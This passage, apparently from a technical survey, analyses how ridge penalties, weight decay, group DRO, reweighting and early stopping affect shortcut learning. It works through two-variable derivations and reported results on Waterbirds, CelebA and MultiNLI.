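This shows that a preference for wide margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning, but it doesn't contradict the equal-margin theorem. In the task of Puli and colleagues, the core feature equals the label exactly, so least squares can fit every example exactly using that feature alone. Lim and colleagues assume some spread in every direction, so no linear classifier has equal margins on all the data. Their setting is closer to that of Sagawa and colleagues, where the core feature is noisy, except that unlimited data makes memorization impossible. Least squares puts weight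 on the shortcut because this reduces the average error, even without a preference for a small norm. Adding a weight penalty to such a fit gives ridge regression.

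## Ridge regression: how a penalty can add reliance on the shortcut

Ridge regression minimizes the average squared error of a linear model plus the penalty λ‖w‖². When there are more training examples than weights and the labels contain some noise, no perfect fit exists, and a single set of weights gives the lowest error. The penalty pulls the weights away from this best fit, rather than choosing among perfect fits as it does for minimum-norm separators. If the core feature and the shortcut are correlated, this pull moves some weight onto the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) calculate the size of this effect in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*.

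### Measuring reliance on the shortcut

Their inputs have a core part x_c and a shortcut part x_s, each made up of d Gaussian numbers. The label is y = w*·x_c plus noise, where w* holds the true weights. The shortcut is correlated with the core part but has no influence of its own on the label. To measure how much a model f relies on it, Bombari and Mondelli keep x_s, replace x_c with an independently drawn core part x̃_c, and compute

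C = Cov(f(x̃_c, x_s), y),

where y is still the label of the original input. With photographs, this would mean replacing a boat with a truck, keeping the blue background, and checking whether the output still leans towards "boat". The new core part carries no information about y, so any covariance must come from the shortcut. A model that ignores x_s has C = 0.

Without a penalty, C is zero on average, however strong the correlation. Let Z be the matrix of training inputs, Y the vector of training labels and ε the label noise. The least-squares solution is

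ŵ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀY = w* + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε,

where w* now includes zeros for the shortcut weights. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the inputs, so the second term averages out. The argument requires ZᵀZ to be invertible, which takes at least as many examples as the model has weights, 2d. With λ > 0, the matrix to invert becomes ZᵀZ + nλI, where n is the number of examples, and w* no longer separates out.

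### Two correlated variables

The smallest example has one core variable and one shortcut variable, both with variance 1 and with correlation α. The label equals the core variable. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength τ, the core weight w_c and the shortcut weight w_s satisfy

(1 + τ)w_c + αw_s = 1 and αw_c + (1 + τ)w_s = α.

Solving these gives

w_c = (1 + τ − α²)/((1 + τ)² − α²), w_s = ατ/((1 + τ)² − α²),

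and C = αw_s = α²τ/((1 + τ)² − α²).

The shortcut weight is positive for every τ > 0. Suppose we start at the true weights (1, 0) and move an amount δ from the core weight to the shortcut weight. The squared norm changes from 1 to 1 − 2δ + 2δ², while the squared error rises from 0 to 2(1 − α)δ². At α = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, the squared norm falls by 0.32 and the error rises by only 0.008. For small δ, the fall in squared norm is roughly proportional to δ and the added error to δ², so even with a tiny penalty, some shift lowers the sum of the error and the penalty.

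The penalty can add reliance on the shortcut even when the shortcut doesn't have a lower norm than the core feature. Putting a weight of 1 on either variable alone gives a squared norm of 1, but splitting that weight equally between them halves the squared norm.

The table gives the results for α = 0.9. The last column shows how often the model's output has the same sign as the core variable once the shortcut is independent of it, assuming Gaussian variables.

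| Penalty τ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | C | Shortcut weight ÷ core weight | Correct sign, independent shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 77% |

C peaks at τ = √(1 − α²), or about 0.44, and then falls because the penalty shrinks the whole predictor. The ratio of the weights, ατ/(1 + τ − α²), keeps rising towards α as τ increases.

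The pattern arises because ridge regression shrinks weights more along directions in which the data vary less. It multiplies the true weight along a direction of variance v by v/(v + τ). The sum of the two variables has variance 1.9 and their difference has variance 0.1, each measured along a direction of length one. At τ = 0.5, ridge regression therefore keeps 79% of the weight along the sum but only 17% along the difference. The difference distinguishes the core variable from the shortcut, so the penalty removes most of the part of the solution that kept the shortcut's weight at zero.

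### From λ to the effective penalty

Theorem 1 of Bombari and Mondelli extends this calculation to many variables and finite data. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, and let P be the matrix that keeps the shortcut coordinates and sets the others to zero. When n and d grow in proportion, C is close, with high probability, to

C_Σ = w*ᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣw*,

where the effective penalty τ is the positive solution of

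1 − λ/τ = (1/n)·tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ).

The vector (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σw* is the ridge solution for unlimited data with penalty τ, and Σw* contains the covariance of each input coordinate with the label. The formula therefore multiplies each shortcut weight by its coordinate's covariance with the label and sums the products, as in the two-variable case.

A finite training set makes τ larger than λ. The trace is at most 2d, so τ is at most λ/(1 − 2d/n) when n exceeds 2d. With d = 400, this bound is 1.67λ for 2,000 examples and 5λ for 1,000. If there are fewer examples than weights, τ stays positive even as λ goes to zero, so C can be positive even when the explicit penalty is negligible.

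Two properties of the data control how quickly C grows. One is how closely the core part determines the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli measure this with the conditional covariance of the shortcut given the core part, known as the Schur complement, and write m for its smallest eigenvalue. The other is the largest eigenvalue M of the shortcut's own covariance, the variance along its most variable direction. They interpret a large M as a sign of a simple shortcut. One of their bounds is

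|C_Σ| ≤ τ·((M − m)/m)·√(V/K),

where V is the variance of the label without its noise and K is the smallest eigenvalue of the core part's covariance. A small m or a large M loosens the bound. In the two-variable case, M = 1 and m = 1 − α² = 0.19, so the bound is 4.26τ, exactly the initial slope of C.

They confirmed both trends on Gaussian data, for linear regression and for a larger nonlinear model described below. C rose as they increased M to about 15 and fell as they increased m.

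### The best λ for ordinary test data

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the λ with the lowest test loss on data from the training distribution lies where C is positive and still rising. Choosing λ by ordinary validation therefore produces a model that relies to some extent on the shortcut. This happens because a penalty reduces the effect of label noise on the weights, and using the shortcut does little harm while the correlation holds.

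They tested this on Gaussian data with d = 400 and either 1,000 or 2,000 examples. C was near zero at small λ, rose, and fell again at large λ. The curve was similar on a two-digit version of MNIST in which about 98% of zeros were blue and 98% of ones were red. They also used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks, with the object as the core part and the background as the shortcut. These images satisfy neither the Gaussian assumption nor the linear rule for the labels, but the experiments still agreed with the theory.

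However, a penalty that raises C can still improve predictions on data where the correlation breaks. Suppose 20 training examples have exactly the covariance of the two-variable case, and the label noise has variance 1. The best penalty is then 2/20 = 0.1. Compared with no penalty, it lowers the test error beyond the unavoidable noise from 0.100 to 0.073, while C rises from 0 to 0.20 on average. On test data where the two variables are independent, this error also falls, from 0.53 to 0.28.

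The error falls because the penalty replaces much of the random reliance on the shortcut, which C does not show, with a smaller, systematic reliance. Without a penalty, the shortcut weight is zero on average, but with 20 examples its standard deviation is 0.51. With 2,000 examples there is little random reliance to remove, so the same penalty of 0.1 raises the error on independent variables from 0.005 to 0.13.

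*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) gives a more general result. If the true weights are random, the best ridge penalty doesn't depend on the covariance of the test inputs. If the true weights are fixed, the best penalty can depend on that covariance, and it can even be negative when the model has more weights than examples.

The benefit of removing accidental reliance also appears in language models. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted linear models, called probes, that predict a person's year of birth from the internal activations of Llama-2-7B. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

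covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n).

Without a penalty, a probe can give a huge weight to a direction with almost no variance because of a chance covariance. Emneby and colleagues tested whether the network used a probe's direction by replacing the activation along it with the value for another person, then comparing the network's predicted decade with that other person's decade of birth. The squared error was 13.7 for the unpenalized probe, the same as with no replacement, and 7.1 for the best ridge probe. With even larger penalties, the error rose again.

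Ridge regression suppresses low-variance directions in both cases. This helps when those directions contain mostly accidental correlations, as in the language model, but in the two-variable case it removes the information that separates the core variable from the shortcut.

### How model size changes the penalty

Bombari and Mondelli use random features to study larger models. The model passes the input through a fixed random layer with p units and trains only the output weights. They prove that its predictions match those of a linear ridge regression with a different penalty that depends on p, so the formula for C still applies.

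A standard approximation shows where that penalty comes from. Split the response of each hidden unit into a linear part with variance a² and a nonlinear remainder with variance b². For a symmetric (odd) activation function and p much larger than n, the equivalent linear penalty is about

(2d/a²)·(b²/n + λ/p).

As p grows, the explicit penalty contributes less, but b²/n remains. The nonlinear remainder acts like separate noise on each example, which affects the linear part much as a ridge penalty would. A very wide model can therefore rely on the shortcut even at λ = 0. Sagawa and colleagues instead attributed the harm from large models to memorizing minority examples under reweighting.

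### Why the shrinking output matters less in classification

Multiplying every weight by 0.01 makes C a hundred times smaller but leaves every predicted class unchanged. The ratio of the weights is therefore more informative than C for a classifier. As τ rises from 0.5 to 10 in the table, C falls from 0.28 to 0.07, but the share of correct signs also falls, from 82% to 77%. When the correlation is intact, the classifier at τ = 10 still gets 93% right, so ordinary test accuracy would hide much of the problem.

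C is also a poor guide to accuracy on minority groups. Suppose both variables take only the values +1 and −1. A correlation of 0.9 then means that they agree on 95% of examples, or ρ = 0.95. The shortcut weight never exceeds 0.9 times the core weight, so the classifier gets every minority example right at any τ. If the shortcut instead takes the values +2 and −2, its contribution to the score is 3.6τ/(τ + 0.76) times that of the core variable. Once τ exceeds about 0.29, the classifier gets every minority example wrong, even at τ = 100, where C is only 0.03.

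The squared loss is another limitation, because it also penalizes outputs that are correct but too large. This difference disappears under a very strong penalty, as it did with a strong output penalty, because both losses then make the weights proportional to each input's covariance with the label. At moderate penalties, the two losses can produce different weights.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that an L2 penalty also favours high-variance directions in logistic regression. Whitening rescales the data so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. In the two-variable case, an L2 penalty on whitened data gives a core weight of 1/(1 + τ) and a shortcut weight of zero, so the predictor shrinks without relying more on the shortcut.

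Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on features from trained networks, fitting only a new logistic regression on top. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another and negation words are the shortcut. The researchers suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, or that the task may require it.

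These tests kept the networks' features fixed, as Bombari and Mondelli's theory does. When ERM trains a whole image network with strong weight decay, the penalty can also change which features the network learns, an effect the ridge formula doesn't cover.

### Penalties meant to suppress shortcuts

If the core and shortcut weights have separate penalties, τ_c and τ_s, the shortcut weight in the two-variable case becomes

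ατ_c/((1 + τ_c)(1 + τ_s) − α²).

This is zero when τ_c is zero. The penalty on the core weight creates the reliance on the shortcut, so penalizing only the shortcut weight would be safe, but it is hard to know which inputs to leave unpenalized.

In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) study this difficulty. They divide a model's inputs into known causes of the label, unknown causes, and shortcuts. Their L2 penalty applies to the unknown causes and the shortcuts, which the model can't distinguish, but not to the known causes. They compare it with an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, and with EYE, which combines L1 and L2. They also test causal effect regularization, which penalizes an input more heavily if its estimated effect on the label is small.

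One of their propositions states that the L2 penalty never increases the size of a shortcut's weight. The two-variable case is a counterexample if the core variable is an unknown cause, because the shortcut's weight rises from 0 to 0.23 at τ = 0.1. Their proof shows that the penalty shrinks the weight vector along the principal directions of the data, which doesn't imply that each weight shrinks.

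Their synthetic experiments also show that L2 can fail to remove a shortcut. The label is 4C₁ − ½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, where C₁ and C₂ are known causes and U₁ and U₂ are unknown ones. When the shortcut was a combination of C₁ and C₂, every penalty removed it, because the unpenalized known causes could supply the same information. When the shortcut was −½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, L1 put all the weight on it, and L2 split the weight between it and the unknown causes.

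The size of the penalties explains both results. Using U₁ and U₂ gives an L1 penalty of 3 and an L2 penalty of 5. The shortcut, standardized to variance 1, can replace U₁ and U₂ with a single weight of 2.29, which gives an L1 penalty of 2.29 and an L2 penalty of 5.25. L1 therefore favours using the shortcut alone. Under L2, the rule for blends in the linear-classifier illustration gives the shortcut a share of 5/(5 + 5.25), or about 49%.

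In another experiment, Hong and colleagues varied the correlation between the shortcut and an unknown cause during training, then made the shortcut independent at test time. As the training correlation rose from about zero to 0.41, the test error increased from 0.0001 to 1.48 with L2 and fell from 0.76 to 0.24 without a penalty. L2 gave a lower test error than no penalty at correlations below 0.06 and a higher one from 0.15 upwards. The unpenalized results are hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues describe a shortcut with its own noise, which the exact least-squares solution would ignore, leaving no test error. Training may have stopped before reaching that solution.

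The penalties also suppressed features that the model needed. When the shortcut was correlated with the unknown causes, L1 and EYE pushed the weights of those causes close to zero. On MultiNLI, penalties above 0.01 reduced the model's use of negation words but also made its predictions worse. Results were better on a coloured digit task, where raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. But the known causes in that task came from a network trained on randomly coloured digits, so the model already had unpenalized features with little information about colour.

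Causal effect regularization worked in all three of Hong and colleagues' main synthetic settings, including one where the shortcut was a noisy copy of the label. However, they set the estimated effects by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which made the shortcut's penalty a thousand times heavier. In practice, someone would have to estimate those effects without knowing which input is the shortcut.

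When Hong and colleagues replaced the linear model with a small neural network, the penalties stopped working even for the shortcut built only from known causes. They applied the penalties only to the first layer, so the network could have compensated for small weights there with larger weights in later layers.

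## Group DRO on bird, face and text data: why it needs strong weight decay

Research on strong weight decay in networks whose layers are all trained began with the 2019 study by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced Waterbirds. They trained the same image networks with ERM and with group DRO, using either ordinary weight decay or 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. The stronger decay raised worst-group accuracy under group DRO and lowered it under ERM.

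### Three datasets with small minority groups

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation word | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the photographs of each kind of bird have the matching background by design. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough minority photographs to measure accuracy on them.

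The correlations in CelebA and MultiNLI were already in the data. According to the group sizes listed by Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) in *What You See is What You Get*, 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the CelebA training set are blond. "Not blond" is therefore the likelier answer for both genders, but a network that uses gender needs stronger evidence from the hair to call a man blond than a woman. Always answering "not blond" would be correct for 85% of the training photographs.

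In MultiNLI, the second sentence of a pair can follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. The shortcut is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. Of the training pairs with such a word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest.

Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, for the photographs and BERT, a language model, for the text. Both started from weights pretrained on other data.

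### Why group DRO changes little after a perfect fit

The group DRO algorithm aims to minimize the largest average training loss L_g(w) over all groups g. It gives each group a coefficient q_g. At each step, it multiplies each q_g by e^(κL_g), where κ is a small constant, and rescales the coefficients to sum to one. It then takes an SGD step in which q_g multiplies the gradient from group g, so groups with high losses gain influence on training.

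This mechanism nearly stops once the network fits everything. If two groups start with equal shares and have losses of 1 and 0.1, with κ = 0.01, the first group has ten times the influence of the second after about 256 steps. If the losses are 0.001 and 0.0001, the same change takes about 256,000 steps.

With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues trained the networks until worst-group training accuracy was at least 99% on all three datasets. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% under both ERM and group DRO. On MultiNLI, it was 65.7% under ERM and 66.4% under group DRO. Average test accuracy was much higher, at about 95% on CelebA and 82% on MultiNLI.

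In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger version of this for linear regression with more weights than examples. Every gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights, whatever importance the objective gives each example. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of weights reachable by such steps fits all the labels exactly. ERM, reweighting and group DRO must therefore end at the same weights if their training loss goes to zero. The researchers confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one.

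A small L2 penalty doesn't change the outcome much. For very wide networks trained with squared error, Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalized group DRO model differs from the unpenalized ERM model by at most a constant times the square root of its remaining training loss. In the six-image experiment, all three methods still reached the same weights with a penalty of 0.1. They reached different weights with a penalty of 10, but the training loss then stayed above zero. Zhai and colleagues' penalty pulls the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero, and the theorems assume training without early stopping.

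The Waterbirds results fit this account less well. ERM and group DRO both reached 100% training accuracy in every group, but worst-group test accuracy was 60.0% with ERM and 76.9% with group DRO. Loss can remain above zero at perfect accuracy, so group DRO may have given the 56 waterbirds on land extra influence before their loss became negligible.

The order of training can also matter. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied group DRO to classifiers already trained with ERM. Their initial losses were often so low that the weights hardly moved, although average accuracy across groups still improved on most datasets.

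### What strong decay does under each objective

Sagawa and colleagues then raised λ until the image networks could no longer fit their training data perfectly. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | λ | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.0001 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
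| CelebA | 0.0001 | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |

Strong weight decay narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under both objectives. On CelebA, the gap in the worst group fell from about 59 points to 3 under ERM and to 7 under group DRO. Once the gap is this small, test accuracy depends mainly on how well the network fits that group's training data.

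As in the earlier example with 1,000 training examples, the objective determines which groups the training errors fall in. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training set, so getting 60% of them wrong lowers ERM's average training accuracy by only half a percentage point. Group DRO keeps the loss on blond men low by allowing errors in the larger groups, and its average test accuracy on CelebA fell from 94.7% to 93.5%.

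Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ here. With strong decay, ERM's average test accuracy on CelebA rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, even though the network still misclassified most blond men.

The evidence that strong decay harms ERM comes mostly from Waterbirds. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so the fall from 41.1% to 37.8% amounts to six photographs and could easily be chance. The fall of nearly 39 points on Waterbirds is much too large to be chance.

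ERM with weight decay doesn't always do this badly. *Elastic Representation* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 78.9% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on CelebA for ERM with decay. Kulynych and colleagues reached 73.0% on CelebA by choosing λ and the stopping time on validation data, close to the 72.8% that Puli and colleagues obtained with a tuned baseline. The collapse to 21.3% occurred with decay strong enough to prevent a fit, and other useful values of λ need not produce it.

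Sagawa and colleagues ran a broader search over λ, stopping time and the group-size adjustment described below, and selected models by worst-group validation accuracy. Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for ERM. Their 2020 study, covered in the next section, found that reweighting also benefits from strong weight decay.

Group DRO also tolerated imperfect group labels. On CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which produced 64 groups. With strong decay, accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender.

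### Early stopping as a substitute

Stopping early also prevents a perfect fit. Sagawa and colleagues trained the image networks with the default λ for one epoch (one pass through the data), instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. They trained BERT for 3 epochs instead of 20. The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Epochs | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
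|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 1 | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 3 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

For group DRO on photographs, training for one epoch worked about as well as strong decay. The two results on CelebA, 86.7% and 88.3%, differ by only three photographs. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) likewise reports that worst-group accuracy under group DRO peaks early and then declines.

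Early stopping also worked on MultiNLI, where the L2 penalty did not. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values of λ from 0.01 to 10 on BERT, and all gave worst-group accuracy similar to or worse than using no penalty.

The λ values they tried were probably not all too small. Their BERT runs used AdamW with a learning rate η that started at 0.00002 and fell linearly. If each step shrinks the weights by the fraction ηλ, decay alone would remove about 1% of each weight over 20 epochs at λ = 0.01, and more than 70% at λ = 1. AdamW might be part of the reason, since it doesn't necessarily favour weights with the smallest ordinary norm. But the image networks used SGD, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the model or task.

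### A smaller gap between training and test accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues explain the benefit of strong decay by its effect on the gap between training and test accuracy within each group. Decay doesn't close this gap equally for all groups. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO at λ = 1.0, the gap was 15.4 points for waterbirds on land and 1.0 point for the largest group. Test accuracy for waterbirds on land was 84.6%, which puts training accuracy at 100%, so the network must have fitted all 56 training photographs in that group even with strong decay.

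They therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's loss and minimized the largest value of

L_g(w) + C/√n_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant chosen on validation data. The added term doesn't depend on w, but it changes which group counts as the worst. With C = 2, it is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for the largest group, so training must push the smaller group's loss about 0.23 lower before the two count equally. Under ERM, the adjustment would only add a constant to the total loss and have no effect.

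The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. With C = 4 on Waterbirds, the adjustment overcorrected, so the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

*FairDropout* (2025) gives more direct evidence that memorization causes much of the gap. The method sets aside some units of a ResNet50 to memorize training examples and switches them off at test time. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 45% with those units on and about 80% with them off. Both tests used the same learned weights, so removing memorized detail can raise worst-group accuracy without any change in weight decay.

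Kulynych and colleagues propose a general account of why regularization helps. They use a property called distributional generalization, which requires a model to behave similarly on training and test data in every measurable respect, including but not limited to its average loss. Formally, for every function φ of an example and the trained model, with values between 0 and 1,

|average of φ on training examples − average of φ on new examples| ≤ δ,

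where the averages also run over possible training sets. A regularized model that makes few mistakes on each group in training should then make few mistakes on each group at test time. The same property also preserves bad behaviour, so a model that neglects a group in training will neglect it at test time too.

They prove that a stable training procedure has this property. Suppose replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of possible trained models by at most δ. Then the trained model is about as likely to classify a training example correctly as it would be if another example had replaced it in training. The average difference between training and test accuracy is therefore at most δ in every group, however small.

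One way to guarantee stability is differentially private training, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. Smaller values of its parameter ε give more privacy. If we ignore a second parameter, which is usually tiny, the gap δ is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). This guarantee is weak at practical settings. Even ε = 2, which is strict by the standards of the CelebA experiments, allows a gap of 76 points.

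The measured gaps were much smaller than that. These are their results for blond men in CelebA:

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD without regularization | 99% | 42% |
| Private training | 41% | 29% |
| Private training, groups sampled equally | 96% | 85% |

These figures closely resemble those for strong decay. With regularization alone, the network did poorly on blond men in both training and test. It did well on them in both when training also put more emphasis on small groups. Private training doesn't penalize the weight norm, so this pattern can occur without such a penalty, although limiting the gradients may also keep the weights from growing.

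Kulynych and colleagues tested on CelebA whether weight decay produces distributional generalization, but they didn't prove that it does. They found that the worst-group gap widened as they reduced weight decay, trained for longer or weakened the privacy guarantee, and that well-chosen decay could narrow the gap on two other image datasets. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, by contrast, reports a consistent gap in all its datasets regardless of regularization strength. Both findings can hold if decay reduces the gap without removing it, as it did for waterbirds on land.

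Gradient noise without the privacy guarantee also worked reasonably well in place of the L2 penalty. Under group DRO, it gave higher worst-group accuracy than the penalty on three of five datasets, including MultiNLI (78.0% versus 75.9%). Kulynych and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, because some validation groups are tiny and validation accuracy differed from test accuracy by up to 5%.

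### What the experiment leaves open about norms

Sagawa and colleagues did not compare the norm of a network that uses the bird with the norm of one that uses the background. Their explanation requires only a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, so it would hold even if the two networks had equal norms. Measuring the total norm wouldn't settle the question, because ResNet50 uses batch normalization and many of its weights can shrink without changing its output.

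The Waterbirds results do hint that the norm plays a role. At λ = 1.0, average training accuracy was 97.6% under ERM and 99.1% under group DRO. ERM did worse on average as well as on the worst group, so on this dataset it didn't sacrifice the minority for better average accuracy. If both runs reached the minimum of their penalized objectives, and if average loss followed average accuracy, the ERM network must have had the smaller norm, because otherwise the group DRO network would have achieved a lower value of ERM's penalized objective. This argument doesn't apply to CelebA, where ERM had the higher average training accuracy.

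But the Waterbirds run may not have reached its minimum. Strong decay made training unstable at the original learning rates, so the researchers lowered the rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 on Waterbirds and from 0.0001 to 0.00001 on CelebA. At the lower rate, 300 epochs on Waterbirds have the same total step size as 3 epochs at the original rate. A single epoch at the original rate had already given group DRO 86.0%, so slower training might explain part of the improvement attributed to λ. Decay also raises the effective learning rate in normalized layers, which would offset some of the cut in the learning rate.

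### Later tests on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison of ERM and group DRO at low and high λ on a current model, but two 2026 papers cover parts of it.

In *Rank2Replace*, Feng, Liao and Lin (2026) varied weight decay and the learning rate separately. They trained a small network on fixed features from a modern image encoder and averaged the results over four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but reduced it from 58.3% to 49.3% at 0.001. The benefit of strong decay can therefore depend on the learning rate. Because the encoder's features were fixed, decay could only affect how the small network used them. The sweep did not include plain ERM.

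In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) used a variant of group DRO to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, to label messages between patients and clinicians. Raising the weight decay λ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered validation loss in all nine groups, by 0.016 to 0.068. They suggest that the stronger decay kept the network from memorizing details of the difficult groups.

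This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The groups are types of message, not combinations of a label and a known shortcut, and there is no matching sweep for ERM. With 1,268 training sentences, batches of three and the default learning rate, weight decay at λ = 0.1 would by itself shrink the trained weights by only about 1% over the whole run. So little shrinkage seems unlikely to produce the reported improvements, some of which may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

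## Reweighting, subsampling and last-layer retraining: how much weight decay each needs

Reweighting, like group DRO, depends on strong weight decay. It changes little once a large model fits all its training data, unless a penalty or early stopping limits the fit. Deleting majority examples until the groups are equal in size and retraining only a network's last layer on balanced data both work over a much wider range of λ. The 2020 study of overparameterization by Sagawa and colleagues compares ERM, reweighting and deletion across model sizes and penalty strengths.

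### Larger models and stronger penalties

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet10, a ten-layer image network, on CelebA with reweighting and weight decay λ = 0.0001, varying the network's width from 1 to 96. At the narrowest width, worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% on test photographs. As the width grew, training error fell to zero and average test error also fell, but worst-group test error rose above 60%.

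The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions on random features computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained network. The best reweighted model had 90 random features, with a worst-group error of 17.7% in training and 26.6% on test data. Among reweighted models large enough to fit the training set perfectly, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%. ERM gave about 44%, so reweighting had lost nearly all its benefit at that size.

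A stronger penalty restores much of the benefit of reweighting. With 10,000 random features, the researchers varied the penalty strength λ from 10⁻⁹ to 100 on Waterbirds and on their synthetic data with a noisy core feature. ERM had a high worst-group error at every λ. Reweighted models had their lowest worst-group error when the penalty was strong enough to keep training error above zero, although their average error was lowest with almost no penalty. Models trained on group-balanced subsets did reasonably well at most values of λ.

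This sweep isolates the penalty's effect better than the group DRO experiments. Logistic regression has no normalization layers, and the solver ran until it converged, so there was no learning rate to adjust along with λ. But the image features were fixed, so the penalty could only change how the classifier used them.

The CelebA evidence is weaker. Sagawa and colleagues compared only λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, because a full sweep would have required a new learning rate for every λ. Wide reweighted networks did much better at λ = 0.1, though a narrow network still had the lowest worst-group error. The learning rate was 0.01 at the smaller λ and 0.0001 at the larger one, so the thousandfold increase in λ raised the product of learning rate and λ only tenfold. Fifty epochs at the lower learning rate also had the same total step size as half an epoch at the higher one, so some of the improvement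 could come from training less. The effect of stronger decay also depended on the learning rate in Feng, Liao and Lin's 2026 sweep of group DRO.

### How example weights lose their effect

Example weights also lose their effect during training when there is no shortcut. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and multiplied the loss of one class by factors down to 1/256. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weighting had no clear relation to the predictions. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The 82% is slightly inflated by comparison, because each weighting's prediction was a majority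 vote over nine seeds.

The effect of reweighting can take a long time to disappear. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme importance weights, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Someone who stops that early may therefore see reweighting work and never see the limit the theory describes.

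An L2 penalty with a coefficient λ of 0.001 preserved some of the importance weights' influence, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton's explanation is that the penalty keeps the network's parameters from growing so large that only the examples nearest the boundary matter, while dropout doesn't limit their size. They also point out that someone who wants one class to count ten times as much has to choose λ as well, and can't tell from the problem which value produces the intended effect.

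Batch normalization also preserved some influence in a residual network, and removing the normalization eliminated that influence. The paper did not find the mechanism. This effect complicates the CelebA results because ResNet10 also uses batch normalization.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extends the theory to nonlinear networks whose output grows as a fixed power of the scale of the weights, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. If such a network can separate the data, then as λ goes to zero the penalized optimum approaches the largest possible margin for its norm, for any example weights that stay between fixed positive bounds. The theorem concerns the global optimum, and two networks with the same smallest margin can still make different predictions.

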